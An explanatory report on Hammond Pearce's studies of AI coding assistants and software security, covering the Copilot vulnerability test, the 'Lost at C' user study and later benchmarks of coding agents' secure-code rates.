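# Hammond Pearce on AI coding assistants and software security

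## Who Hammond Pearce is and what he tells developers

Hammond Pearce is a New Zealand computer engineer at UNSW Sydney who studies the security of hardware and software. He is best known for his work on code assistants, tools that suggest or write code for a programmer. These tools are built on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text or code to predict what comes next. In 2021 and 2022, Pearce and his co-authors released three early studies of the security of code assistants. In one they tested GitHub's Copilot, in another they examined whether language models can repair insecure code, and in the third they compared people who programmed with an assistant to people who programmed without one. His advice to developers has changed little since then. He tells them to use the tools but check what they produce.

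Pearce earned a bachelor's degree in 2014 and a PhD in 2020, both in computer systems engineering at the University of Auckland, according to his UNSW biography. He spent part of 2019 at NASA's Ames research centre in California, and has also worked as a web developer and as an electronics contractor on battery management systems. He was a research assistant professor at New York University (NYU) from 2020 to 2023, then moved to UNSW. "I very much describe myself as a computer engineer, not a computer scientist," he told UNSW's *AI Insider* (2026), adding that he mostly focuses on building things. For his teaching, he makes cheap circuit boards that students attack and then learn to defend.

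He came to language models through hardware too. Engineers describe digital circuits in languages such as Verilog, and software turns those descriptions into a physical design. In *DAVE*, Pearce, Tan and Karri (2020) asked whether a language model could write Verilog from a description in plain English. They took GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on about eight million web pages, and trained it further on pairs of English tasks and Verilog answers, which a small program generated by filling in templates. One task described an aeroplane call button that turns a light on and a cancel button that turns it off.

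The model answered 94.8% of the test tasks correctly. To check whether it had just memorised sentence patterns, the team kept some templates out of the training. On five of six such templates that spelled out the circuit step by step, the model scored at least 95%, and on the sixth it got 143 of 200 right. But these were beginners' exercises, and one generator produced both the training tasks and the test tasks, so the figure is little evidence of how the model would perform on real chip design. Pearce said in 2026 that "it sort of worked". Some in the technology world dismissed it as a gimmick, and a magazine "savaged" it, which delighted him because no technology magazine had written about his work before.

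### Predicting code, and judging whether it is safe

A language model writes code one small piece at a time. *In Need of 'Pair' Review*, a 2022 conference talk by Pearce, Tan and colleagues, gives a simplified example in Java. After "public static void", a model might assign a probability of 92% to "main", 6% to "add" and 1% to "update". The software picks a continuation, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure does not measure whether the code is good. *Asleep at the Keyboard* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) explains that the model produces the most likely completion, which is not necessarily the best one for security or anything else.

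GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where many programmers store and share code, released Copilot as a technical preview on 29 June 2021. Copilot ran on OpenAI's Codex models, which OpenAI made by further training its general model GPT-3 on code from GitHub. As a programmer typed, Copilot sent part of the file to a remote server and suggested a continuation. It showed the suggestion with the highest confidence score first, and the programmer could open a window to see the others.

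Pearce's studies judge such suggestions using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of security weaknesses that the American organisation MITRE maintains. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection, in which a program pastes a user's text straight into a database command, so a malicious user can type in their own commands. The same piece of code can have several weaknesses. Pearce and colleagues give the example of a shopping-list program that asks how many items the user wants and reserves that much memory without checking the answer. That is improper input validation (CWE-20), and because a huge number would reserve a huge amount of memory, it is also CWE-789. A negative number would wrap around into a large positive one, which is CWE-190.

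Reading thousands of programs by hand takes too long, so where it could, the team used static analysis, which automatically checks source code for faulty patterns without running it. Their tool, CodeQL, which GitHub also owns, builds a map of how a program fits together and searches it for known mistakes. It is good at finding SQL injection but less good at finding errors that depend on the size of a block of memory. Some weaknesses also depend on facts outside the code, such as which types of uploaded file count as dangerous on a particular website. The researchers judged many of those cases themselves.

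In all this work, code is "vulnerable" if it contains a known type of weakness, whether or not anyone could exploit it. Whether someone could depends on who the attacker is and what they can reach. The shopping-list program does little harm on its owner's laptop, where only the owner can enter a bad number. Behind a public website, the same code might let a stranger use up the server's memory. Pearce put the note "Vulnerable != Exploitable" ("!=" means "is not equal to") on his slides in both 2022 and 2023. His percentages are therefore the share of programs that contain a weakness, not the rate of successful attacks.

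### What he has published and said, by date

Pearce joined the waiting list for Copilot within an hour of its release, he told NYU Tandon's *Award-winning Tandon researchers are exposing the flaws underwriting AI-generated code*, an article from the university's engineering school. The tool impressed him, and he left it switched on while he worked on personal projects. After a few days he noticed that it was introducing bugs and possible security flaws, and he took the problem to colleagues. What followed, in order:

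- August 2021: *Asleep at the Keyboard*, the test of Copilot on its own, in which about 40% of the programs turned out to be vulnerable. It won a Distinguished Paper Award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022.
- December 2021: *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair*, on whether models can fix vulnerable code without special training for the job.
- August 2022: *Lost at C*, the user study, in which students wrote a program in the language C with or without an assistant.
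- 10 August 2022: a talk on the Copilot results at Black Hat USA, a large security conference, by Pearce and Tan (2022).
- 16 August 2023: a talk on all three studies at Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO.
- 10 February 2026: the interview with UNSW, his most recent public account of this work.

He has also continued his hardware research. In a 2025 article with Jason Blocklove and Ramesh Karri, which NYU Tandon summarised, he looked at how language models can be used for deliberate harm. Contestants in a student competition used them to plant hidden flaws in chip designs, and two teams of undergraduates with little background in the field succeeded.

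The three studies are joint work. *Asleep at the Keyboard* has five authors, so its recommendations are not Pearce's alone. His talks and interviews are better evidence of what he chooses to stress, though he presented at Black Hat with Benjamin Tan, a co-author at the University of Calgary, and writers chose the quotations in the news articles. Press articles also get some details wrong. For example, NYU Tandon's gives the number of programs Copilot produced as 1,692, but the paper reports 1,689.

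### Stay awake, and use other tools

Pearce and colleagues conclude their 2021 paper, *Asleep at the Keyboard*, by saying that developers "should remain vigilant ('awake')" when they use Copilot, and that Copilot should ideally work with security tools "during both training and generation". A later reprint in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* repeats this advice word for word.

The paper does not explain what the second recommendation would involve. On a natural reading, security tools would find faulty code before a model trains on it, and would scan each suggestion the model generates before a programmer relies on it. Only the assistant's maker can screen the training code, but a developer can scan suggestions alone with a tool such as CodeQL. GitHub already told users in its documentation to combine Copilot with "testing practices and security tools, as well as your own judgment",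 so the advice was not new for individual programmers. The paper added a measurement of how much checking the tool needed and a demand on the companies that train the models.

The two recommendations also depend on each other. A scanner misses whatever it has no rule for, and it has no information about what the program is for. NYU Tandon's *AI can write code like humans* quotes Pearce as saying that vulnerabilities often come from "a lack of context that a developer needs to know". Someone with that context still has to read the code.

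Pearce and his co-authors worried that novices may trust whichever suggestion Copilot offers first. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an NYU co-author, spoke of a "multiplication effect" when people who give security little thought use the tool. Pearce told NYU Tandon that many people, including cybersecurity experts, would be so amazed at the time Copilot saved them that they would "maybe not think about the implications". He had been amazed himself, and it took him some days to notice the bugs. The team tried to make the paper easy to follow so that even newcomers to security could see where they might go wrong.

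The researchers kept using Copilot in their own projects and were not telling developers to stop. Dolan-Gavitt described coding on an aeroplane without it: "I forgot how painful it was to write everything by hand." In a 2022 CSO Online article that The Cyber Post reposted, Pearce said of code assistants that "there's certainly a lot of good to be had".

Pearce and Tan put the same position to security professionals in their Black Hat talk. They cited press figures showing that Copilot's suggestions made up more than 30% of new code in languages such as Java and Python, and that half of the developers who tried it kept using it. Then they asked the audience, "How much do you trust your devs (and processes) currently?" The question is fair because people wrote the flawed code that Copilot was trained on, and a company that reviews its employees' work badly will review Copilot's work badly too.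 Their last slide before the questions read "Copilot should remain a Co-pilot".

### The 2023 talk: three questions and four kinds of trust

By August 2023 the other two studies were finished, and Pearce could compare Copilot's failings with those of people. In the Data61 talk, *Bugs Begin, Bugs Begone*, Pearce (2023) organised the research around three questions: how often language models emit bugs, what happens when people use the models, and whether the models can fix bugs instead. In his closing slides, he answered that the models emit bugs around 40% of the time in contexts where security matters, that people make such mistakes at about the same rate and also pass on the model's mistakes, and that the models have some ability to repair code. The second answer softens the 2021 message considerably, because a rate of 40% sounds less alarming if human programmers do no better.

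He had opened the talk by asking what we need before we can have real AI "pair programmers". (In pair programming, two people write code together, each checking the other, and GitHub had marketed Copilot as an "AI pair programmer".) His answer was trust, in four things:

- the training process and data
- the hosting provider
- the model's outputs
- the combination of human and AI

Pearce lists these in his slides without arguing for them, but his earlier work suggests a reason for each. Copilot's training data included a vast amount of public code that nobody had vetted. The hosting provider matters because programmers send their code to a company's servers and get suggestions from a model that they cannot inspect and that the company may change at any time. Pearce noted in the same talk that the only model in the repair study that could run locally was one his own team had trained. The Copilot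 test is relevant to the outputs, and the user study to the combination.

This position is broader than "stay awake". A careful programmer can check the outputs and watch how she responds to them, but she can do almost nothing about the training data or the hosting provider except choose a different product. On the 2023 account, then, much of the responsibility lies with the companies that build and run the models, and developers can't make up for it by being vigilant.

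### The 2026 interview, and coding agents

In February 2026, Pearce told UNSW that his team had examined the security of the code that early Copilot produced and "found that it was pretty bad". He was talking about the 2021 tool, and he made no general claim in the interview about how secure the code from current assistants is.

Pearce's warning about current models concerned hardware. He said language models can do useful things there but often get designs wrong, and the errors catch out anyone who lacks the knowledge to spot them: "even me, I'll get trapped". He has missed errors in designs, had the hardware made, and then found that it did not work. He gave two reasons for the problem. Models have far fewer hardware designs than software to learn from, and hardware gives slow feedback. A programmer can run new code within seconds and see it fail, while some faults in a circuit show up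 only after somebody has built it.

Pearce has said little publicly about coding agents, which take on whole programming tasks, editing files and running commands with little supervision. They have changed programming a good deal since Copilot offered a few lines at a time. His UNSW biography lists "autonomous coding" among the subjects he supervises, but he did not discuss agents in the 2026 interview, and he has made no prominent public statement on them or on "vibe coding", the practice of accepting generated code without reading it closely. Other researchers have studied agents, and repeated patterns, a concern raised in *Asleep at the Keyboard*, remain a problem. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that leading agents carry weaknesses from a project's existing code into the new code they write.

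## How often Copilot wrote vulnerable code when tested alone

When GitHub released Copilot, nobody had systematically tested the security of code written by a language model. OpenAI's paper on Codex had looked at only one kind of weakness, poor settings for encryption, and called for a larger study. Pearce and colleagues carried one out in *Asleep at the Keyboard*. They gave Copilot unfinished programs, let it complete them with no programmers involved, and counted how many of the results were vulnerable.

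### How the test worked

The team started from MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. They dropped seven, mostly because nobody could judge them from a short piece of code. For each of the other 18, they prepared three scenarios, which were short unfinished programs in C or Python that a careless completion would make vulnerable. They took some scenarios from CodeQL's documentation and some from MITRE's examples, and wrote the rest.

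One scenario in C generates three random decimal numbers and ends with a comment asking for code to convert them to text. Copilot's top suggestion set aside 32 characters for each number, but a number can take 47, plus one to mark the end. The program can therefore write past that space and overwrite adjacent memory. This is an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787), which MITRE ranked first on its list. Nine of Copilot's 19 usable completions had the flaw.

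The procedure was the same for every scenario:

1. Ask Copilot for 25 completions and insert each into the unfinished program.
2. Repair trivial slips such as a missing brace, then discard duplicates and anything that still does not compile.
3. Check each remaining program for the one CWE that the scenario targets, using CodeQL where possible and reading the code by hand where not.

The researchers called a program vulnerable only if it definitely contained the weakness. If Copilot built a dangerous database command but stopped before sending it, the program passed. If a completion passed a visitor's name to another function that might make it safe, they assumed it did. They also ignored every weakness except the targeted one, so a login page could pass a test on password storage while being vulnerable to SQL injection. These choices lower the measured vulnerability rate, although CodeQL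 may occasionally have flagged a safe program.

Pearce and his colleagues did not test whether the programs worked. If a scenario asked for code to delete a record and Copilot wrote code to add one, that did not affect whether they counted the code as vulnerable.

### The results

| Part of the study | Scenarios | Programs | Vulnerable | Top suggestion vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set, C | 25 | 513 | 258 (50.3%) | 13 of 25 |
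| Main set, Python | 29 | 571 | 219 (38.4%) | 11 of 29 |
| Variations on one SQL task, Python | 17 | 407 | 152 (37.3%) | 4 of 17 |
| Hardware, Verilog | 18 | 198 | 56 (28.3%) | 7 of 18 |
| All | 89 | 1,689 | 685 (40.6%) | 35 of 89 |

The percentages here are calculated from the paper's counts. The paper gives 40.73% for the total and 25.53% for 4 of 17, which is 23.5%, but these errors change nothing important.

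In the main set, 477 of 1,084 programs (44%) were vulnerable. The overall figure of "about 40%" is lower partly because almost a quarter of all the programs are answers to a single SQL task, so it depends a good deal on how the team divided its effort.

The share of vulnerable programs also varied widely by weakness. Only 12 of 63 programs (19%) were open to cross-site scripting, where a web page displays a visitor's text without neutralising it, so an attacker can insert a script. For path traversal, where a specially written file name lets a user reach files outside the permitted folder, 29 of 48 programs (60%) were vulnerable. Copilot did worst in C programs that request memory and must check that they received it. Of these 66 programs, 58 left out the check. In one of those scenarios all 24 completions were vulnerable, even though Copilot gave its top suggestion a confidence score of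 0.96 out of 1, so a high score did not mean the code was safe.

The lower rate of vulnerable code in Verilog does not mean Copilot was better at secure hardware, because the team chose six hardware weaknesses that they could judge by hand, so the two sets of tasks are not equally difficult. Copilot also produced fewer usable programs in Verilog, with an average of 11 per scenario against 20 in the main set, and none for one scenario. It often mixed in keywords from related languages, which the team attributed mostly to the smaller amount of Verilog in its training data.

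### Safe code nearby, unsafe code nearby

In the SQL part of the study, the researchers varied the prompt for one task, in which Copilot had to write a Python function that removes an email address from every subscription in a database. To avoid SQL injection, the function must pass the address separately from the database command, so that the database treats it only as data. With the original prompt, 6 of 25 completions were vulnerable.

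The team then added another database function to the same file. None of Copilot's 18 completions was vulnerable when the added function was safe, but 17 of 18 were when it was unsafe.

Nothing else the researchers tried produced a difference nearly as large as the one between 0 of 18 and 17 of 18, which is far too wide to be chance. Asking for the code to be written "in a secure manner" gave 10 vulnerable completions out of 25, and a note that someone had fixed an SQL injection vulnerability gave 12 out of 25. Naming the lead author of a popular Python library as the file's author lowered the number to 4 of 25, while naming Hammond Pearce raised it to 11 of 24. With so few completions per prompt, a change from 6 to 10 or 12 could easily be chance, and Pearce and his co-authors concede that their samples may be too small for statistical conclusions. The experiment therefore gives no sign that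 asking for security helped, but it does not prove that asking did harm.

One would expect this from a program that predicts which code fits the code before it. An assistant is therefore most likely to write unsafe code in projects that already contain it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* found that coding agents in 2026 have the same problem.

### Is the training data to blame?

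Pearce claims more broadly that models repeat insecure patterns from their training data. In NYU Tandon's *Why you can't trust AI-generated autocomplete code to be secure*, he called Copilot "very good at coming up with novel code" but said it will also reproduce patterns.

The paper's best example of Copilot repeating outdated practices is password storage. A careful website stores passwords as hashes, scrambled versions that are hard to turn back into the originals. Programmers once considered a method called MD5 safe for this, and later a single round of a stronger method, SHA-256. By 2021 neither was good enough, because the recommended methods repeat the scrambling many times to slow down anyone guessing passwords. Old code on GitHub still uses the old methods, and Copilot kept suggesting them. In the first password scenario 18 of 20 programs were vulnerable, and in the second 17 of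 20. When the file imported bcrypt, a modern password-hashing tool, the number fell to 5 of 21, though the top suggestion was still vulnerable.

The first of these prompts asked for a page that registers users and hashes their passwords, but included no hashing code to imitate, so Copilot almost certainly picked up MD5 in training. It is harder to establish that Copilot makes each mistake often because of how common the mistake is in its training data. Pearce and colleagues only "theorize" this, and they warn readers not to draw conclusions about the security of GitHub code in general, since they knew of no study that had measured it. The SQL experiment shows that nearby code affects Copilot's output, but does not establish where the model's habits come from.

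To test the theory, researchers would need to count the weaknesses in the training code and compare them with those in the output, or retrain the model on cleaner code. The team could do neither with a closed product. This problem extends beyond Copilot. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI Generated Code*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, criticises "inadequate transparency" about what models learn from.

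Pearce and his co-authors had a related theory that good code tends to appear near other good code. In one scenario with no database details in the prompt, 11 of 22 programs contained hard-coded credentials such as passwords. When the prompt already loaded its database password from a safer place, only 1 of 22 did. But with the same improvement to the SQL prompt, 8 of 25 completions were open to injection, slightly more than before. Copilot seems to have repeated the good practice it saw in the prompt without writing better code in general.

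*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that models reproduce flawed code from memory. The researchers removed code from real software projects with known vulnerabilities and asked six coding agents to rewrite it from a description. The agents had no internet access, and the researchers had deleted the project's history and every other copy they could find. Security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each model and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original code from memory, including the vulnerability. This strongly supports Pearce, since nothing was left in the project to copy from. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote its own code and still left out basic defences, so memorised flaws can't fully explain the vulnerabilities.

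### What the 40% figure measures

The 40% is the share of programs that were vulnerable in scenarios the researchers wrote so that a weakness was possible, not the share of all Copilot's code that is vulnerable. The study contains no tasks like sorting a list of names, where there is little chance of SQL injection. NYU Tandon's *It's like GPT-3 but for code* said that Copilot produced vulnerable software "a full 40 percent of the time", without mentioning how the team chose the tasks. Pearce was more careful in his 2023 talk, limiting the figure to contexts in which security matters.

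Pearce and his co-authors acknowledge that their scenarios are "artificial". They note that real projects are messier and give the model much more surrounding code, which could lead to safer suggestions if that code is good.

*Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, an article by the same researchers as *Secure Coding with AI* (2025), argues that small artificial tasks tend to produce a high proportion of insecure code. For their own study, they took 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code from DevGPT, a public collection of developers' conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They confirmed vulnerabilities in 48 of the pieces, or about 2%.

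The same article says that earlier studies inflated their results because the prompts often contained partly vulnerable code. This is mostly wrong about Pearce's study, whose scenarios did not initially contain the targeted weakness, except for the SQL prompt with the deliberately unsafe function. The standard SQL prompt did include a different weakness, a hard-coded database password, but replacing the password did not reduce the number of SQL injections.

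The 2% figure is probably too low as a general rate. The researchers first ran automatic scanners and then checked the warnings by hand, so they missed whatever the scanners missed, and many of the snippets were fragments without the surrounding program needed to judge them. The two figures are also compatible. Suppose that one piece of code in twenty does something where a security mistake is possible, and that the model gets 40% of those wrong. Then 2% of all the code would be vulnerable. (The one in twenty is only an illustration, as neither study measured it.)

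*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) cites another study of real code, by Fu and colleagues, that found a much higher rate. About 36% of the Copilot-written snippets they collected from public GitHub projects had weaknesses, of 42 kinds in all. Estimates range from 2% to 36%, so nobody has a reliable rate for everyday code. For code that handles passwords, uploaded files or database commands, Pearce's figure was the more useful warning about the Copilot of 2021.

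### Copilot in 2023

Majdinasab and colleagues repeated the Python part of the main experiment with a newer Copilot and found 112 of 411 programs vulnerable, or 27%. They give the original rate as 36.5%, but they miscopied one row of the earlier results, and the correct figure is 38.4%. In February 2023 GitHub had announced a filter against hard-coded passwords, SQL injection and path traversal. None of the 47 new programs in the hard-coded password scenarios was vulnerable, although a newer version of CodeQL may account for part of the drop. But in one SQL scenario, the number of vulnerable programs rose from 12 of 25 to 19 of 27.

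Some of the improvement may not be real. The biggest gains included those in the three password-hashing scenarios, where the original team had marked MD5 as vulnerable. The 2023 team chose to ignore the strength of the hashing method and passed many of these programs because the code contained errors. Without those scenarios, the rate of vulnerable code fell only from 35% to 30%.

*Communications of the ACM* republished a shortened version of *Asleep at the Keyboard* in 2025. The results are unchanged, and Pearce and colleagues added no comment on later versions of Copilot. The shorter text omits the warning about judging GitHub as a whole. It also states that every scenario produced vulnerable code at least once, but its table shows that none of the 18 programs in a scenario about checking web addresses was vulnerable. A companion essay, *Unsafe Code Still a Hurdle Copilot Must Clear*, attributes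 Copilot's faults to "garbage in, garbage out", which is more definite than the "we theorize" of Pearce and colleagues. The essay does caution that the test programs are synthetic and that the rate in practice might differ.

### The models of 2026

Newer tests check whether code works as well as whether it is secure. In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report published results on 200 tasks for two of Google's Gemini models (3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reported that 83% to 95% of the answers worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the weakness that the task was designed to expose. (Checkmarx's *The Weather Report*, the funder's page about the study, gives 24% to 36% as a share of the working code. Since most answers worked, the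 difference is small.)

Checkmarx sells software that scans code for vulnerabilities, so it benefits from the finding that AI-written code needs scanning. It says that Kabanov's organisation kept full control of the tests and conclusions. Checkmarx also didn't create either set of tasks. One set, SusVibes, comes from academic researchers, and Zhao reported a similar pattern when presenting it. The best agent solved 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% securely.

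The October 2026 test by Wu and colleagues is more demanding and includes models released as late as August. Its 450 tasks are built from 150 real vulnerabilities, and the instructions never mention security. The researchers tested each result by attacking the finished program, which gives better evidence than matching code against suspicious patterns. The six agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. They produced code that was both working and secure in 16.4% to 25.1% of tasks, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate. Many of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes one of the six models, but its model ranked in the middle.

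The results of 60% non-vulnerable in 2021 and 25% secure in 2026 do not show that the tools have become worse, because the tests were different. Pearce's team asked for a few lines of code and did not check that they worked, while these agents had to write anything from one function to thousands of lines. The objection to hand-picked tasks still applies in part. The projects are real, but the researchers chose places where a vulnerability had already occurred and favoured difficult cases.

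Asking for secure code has become more effective in at least one of these tests. When Wu and colleagues added a single sentence requesting it, the share of GPT-5.6-Sol's code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained 15.6 and 16.9 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1. Kabanov found a much smaller benefit of 1 to 8 points on tasks in existing projects. He got a larger gain by having the model list possible attacks before writing code and review the code afterwards, which raised the rate to 47–56% but took four to five times as much computation. Some models' planning notes included the right defence, but it was missing from their code.

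Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested whether newer models are safer by giving old and new models the same 119 short tasks. They collected 100 answers per task from each of 32 models from seven developers. Every developer's newest generation wrote working, secure code more often than its oldest. But on a single attempt, the newest flagship models still wrote working but insecure code between 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the time. These rates are much lower than in the test by Wu's team, probably in part because each task involves only a single function.

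Progress has also been uneven. OpenAI's newest models sometimes wrote code that reads beyond the end of a block of memory in tasks where GPT-4o never did. Nearly every model, old or new, wrote code that doesn't remove line breaks from text before logging it, which lets an attacker forge log entries.

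## What happened when people wrote code with an assistant

About 40% of the programs Copilot wrote were vulnerable in scenarios that invited mistakes, but that figure doesn't measure how an assistant affects the security of a person's code. Programmers can reject or correct bad suggestions, and they also write plenty of vulnerable code without help. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised experiment that compared people who had an assistant with people who didn't.

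### The shopping-list experiment

The team recruited students, mostly from two university software courses. Of the 105 who signed up, 58 handed in code, 29 with the assistant and 29 without. They had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, and received $50 even if they didn't finish. They could search the web but not ask other people for help. Seven said they had never programmed in C before.

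The program keeps its items in a linked list, where each item stores the memory address of the next. In C, programmers manage these addresses themselves, so mistakes are easy to make and often serious. The researchers deliberately made the task more awkward than usual, for example by numbering the items from one instead of zero.

The assistant imitated Copilot and ran on one of OpenAI's Codex models. When a student stopped typing for three quarters of a second, it showed a short suggestion in grey, which she could accept or type over. For comparison, the researchers had Codex models write 30 complete programs on "autopilot". For each function, they kept the first version that compiled.

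CodeQL made too many errors on this code to be useful, so three of the researchers together read all 58 student programs and five of the autopilot programs, which took 22 hours. They did not know which group each student program came from. They counted a weakness as severe if it was on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous.

One function turns an item into a line of text, such as "2 * milk @ $1.50 price ea", and writes it into a block of memory that another part of the program set aside. The maximum length, 100 characters, appears near the top of the file, where it is easy to miss. The assistant suggested the C function sprintf, which writes the whole text however long it is. A second-year student submitted this code unchanged, and it passed the basic tests. But a user could enter a name too long for the block, causing an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787). The function snprintf avoids this by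 stopping at a limit that the programmer sets.

Students without the assistant often made the same mistake. Among the copies of this function that compiled, the reviewers counted 16 out-of-bounds writes in the control group's 21 copies and 26 in the assisted group's 26.

### No more than 10% worse

An ordinary statistical test looks for a difference between two groups. A small study can miss a real difference, so finding none proves little. Medical researchers face this problem when they want to show that a new drug's side effects are tolerable, so they use a non-inferiority test. They decide in advance how much worse a result they would accept, assume that the truth is worse than that, and check whether the data are strong enough to reject the assumption.

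Sandoval and colleagues set this margin at 10%, which is the largest increase they were prepared to tolerate, not an increase they observed. The test starts from the assumption that the assisted group's average number of severe weaknesses per line is more than 1.1 times the control group's. A low p-value means that the observed results would be unlikely if that were true.

The assisted group averaged up to 22% fewer severe weaknesses per line. The difference had a p-value of 0.04 for functions that compiled and 0.06 for those that also passed the basic tests. The paper describes both results as significant, but only the first meets the usual threshold of 0.05. The second matters more in practice, since programmers are more likely to release code that passes its tests.

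Counting by function instead of by line slightly reverses the order:

| Group | Functions that compiled | Severe weaknesses | Per function | Per function, if it passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 139 | 290 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Assisted | 204 | 451 | 2.21 | 2.24 |
| Autopilot (five programs) | 49 | 99 | 2.02 | 2.39 |

Neither measure is clearly better. Counting per line makes a long-winded function look safer than a short one with the same mistakes, while counting per function ignores how much each function does. The results also varied between functions. The assisted group averaged 3.67 severe weaknesses in the function that updates an item, compared with 2.71 for the control group, but did better in the function that removes duplicates, averaging 0.93 compared with 1.67.

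The assisted group also wrote more code and passed more tests, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Pearce left out this caveat in his 2023 slides, where he wrote that assistants "improve functional correctness".

### Where the bugs came from

The researchers had logged every accepted suggestion, so they could trace the origin of 564 weaknesses in the assisted group's programs. Code suggested by the model had about as many weaknesses per line as code the students wrote. The students' own code made up 60% of the total and contained 63% of the weaknesses, while suggestions, edited or not, made up 34% of the code and contained 36% of the weaknesses.

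Sandoval and colleagues think this makes sense because a language model continues the text it receives, so its output tends to match the quality of its input. This is still partly true of coding agents. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* reports that agents copied more weaknesses when instructed to follow the existing style, and that warning them about the existing code reduced the copying but did not stop it.

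The team followed one bug more closely. To store an item's name safely, a program has to copy the text. If it copies only the text's address, another part of the program may later release the memory holding the text, and the list will point to text that is no longer there. This use-after-free weakness (CWE-416) was more common in the assisted group than in the control group. Of the 24 assisted students whose records the paper lists, 17 first encountered the bug in a suggestion. One student received 20 suggestions containing it, accepted ten, and finished with five instances, more than anyone else. But two students made the mistake without receiving any suggestion that contained it.

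Students who accepted the most suggestions containing bugs generally had the most bugs at the end. The assistant may not be the whole cause, since a student who misses a mistake in a suggestion would probably also miss it in her own code. Once a bug was in a file, the assistant also suggested it again.

Students often changed a suggestion's variable names but left its bug in place, and they did not seem to use the time they saved to fix mistakes. The researchers therefore proposed marking risky lines with something like the "nutritional labels" on food, so that programmers would check those lines as they worked.

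In *HiLDe*, Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea. Their tool uses a second model to pick out the choices that matter, then shows the alternatives with short explanations. They note that an earlier study found no benefit from simply highlighting code the model is unsure about, and that a model can be confident about a bad choice. Eighteen people, mostly students, each did two tasks with this tool and two with an ordinary assistant. They averaged 2.67 vulnerabilities with the tool and 3.89 with the ordinary assistant, a 31% drop. They also took about twice as long to accept a suggestion, 76 seconds instead of 36. The researchers chose tasks on which the model was likely to write vulnerable code, so the benefit in everyday work is probably smaller.

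### How Pearce's view changed

In *Lost at C*, Pearce and his co-authors write that security concerns about assistants "might not be as severe as initially suggested", though they call for larger and more varied studies. A year later, Pearce said at Data61 that people produce bugs "at around the same rate" as language models and also propagate the models' bugs.

Pearce did not withdraw the earlier finding, and the 40% figure is on the same slide. The Copilot test measured how often the model's code was vulnerable, but it had no human baseline. The user study added one. An SQL injection vulnerability written by Copilot is just as dangerous if a student might have written it too. But the comparison weakens the case for banning assistants, since a company that banned them would still have to find the bugs its own programmers write.

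The claim "around the same rate" is based on the similar rates within the shopping-list experiment. It does not mean that 40% of people's programs are vulnerable. Pearce's team never gave the Copilot scenarios to people, and the students' functions had about two severe weaknesses each.

### Do assistants really add no new risk?

*Lost at C* also makes the stronger claim that using language models "does not introduce new security risks", but its experiment is too small and narrow to support this.

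One problem is the 10% margin, which Sandoval and colleagues borrowed from medical research. They say that nobody has agreed on an acceptable increase in vulnerabilities. Even where the test succeeded, the true increase could have been just under 10%, which a bank might not accept.

Almost half of those who signed up never handed in code. If struggling students gave up more often without an assistant, those left in the control group would have been unusually capable, making the assistant look worse than it was. The opposite pattern would make it look better than it was. The final groups were similar in size and experience, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out either bias.

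The participants were students, and professionals might be better at spotting bad suggestions. The team cites earlier research that found no difference between students and experienced developers in writing secure code, though a larger study in 2026 found that experience helped.

The experiment's most serious limitation is probably that it used only one task. The shopping list tests how people handle memory in C, but it has no passwords, encryption or database, so the experiment can't show whether people would accept, for example, the outdated password methods that Copilot suggested.

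### The Stanford study

At Stanford University, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, did include encryption and a database, and reached a much more worrying conclusion. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Sandoval and colleagues | Perry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 58, of whom 29 had an assistant | 47, of whom 33 had an assistant |
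| Time | Two weeks | Two hours |
| Languages | C | Python, JavaScript and C |
| Tasks | 11 functions of one program | Five short, separate tasks |
| Assistant | Suggested code as people typed | Answered requests in a separate window |
| Main measure | Severe weaknesses per line | Share of answers that were secure |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. When they had to encrypt a message, about half wrote insecure code, compared with 14% of the control group. Only 12% safely restricted a program to files in one folder, compared with 29% of the control group. In the SQL task, the paper's text says that 36% of the assisted answers and 7% of the control group's were open to injection, but its table gives 21% for the control group. If the table is right, the difference could easily be due to chance.

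The evidence is also weaker than the headline result suggests. The control group had only 14 people, so each person's answer changed its result by seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues controlled for people's backgrounds and corrected for testing several tasks at once, the assistant's effect was not significant for any single task. For all tasks combined, it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056).

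Participants with the assistant also tended to be more confident than the control group that their answers were secure, even though those answers were often less secure. On the file task, participants who wrote insecure code rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.5 for those who wrote secure code. Pearce and his colleagues had feared something close to this about novices in 2021, but *Lost at C* did not measure it.

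The studies' results differ least in C, the only language they have in common. Perry and colleagues found no large difference in security on their C task, although people with the assistant more often let numbers grow too large for the memory that held them.

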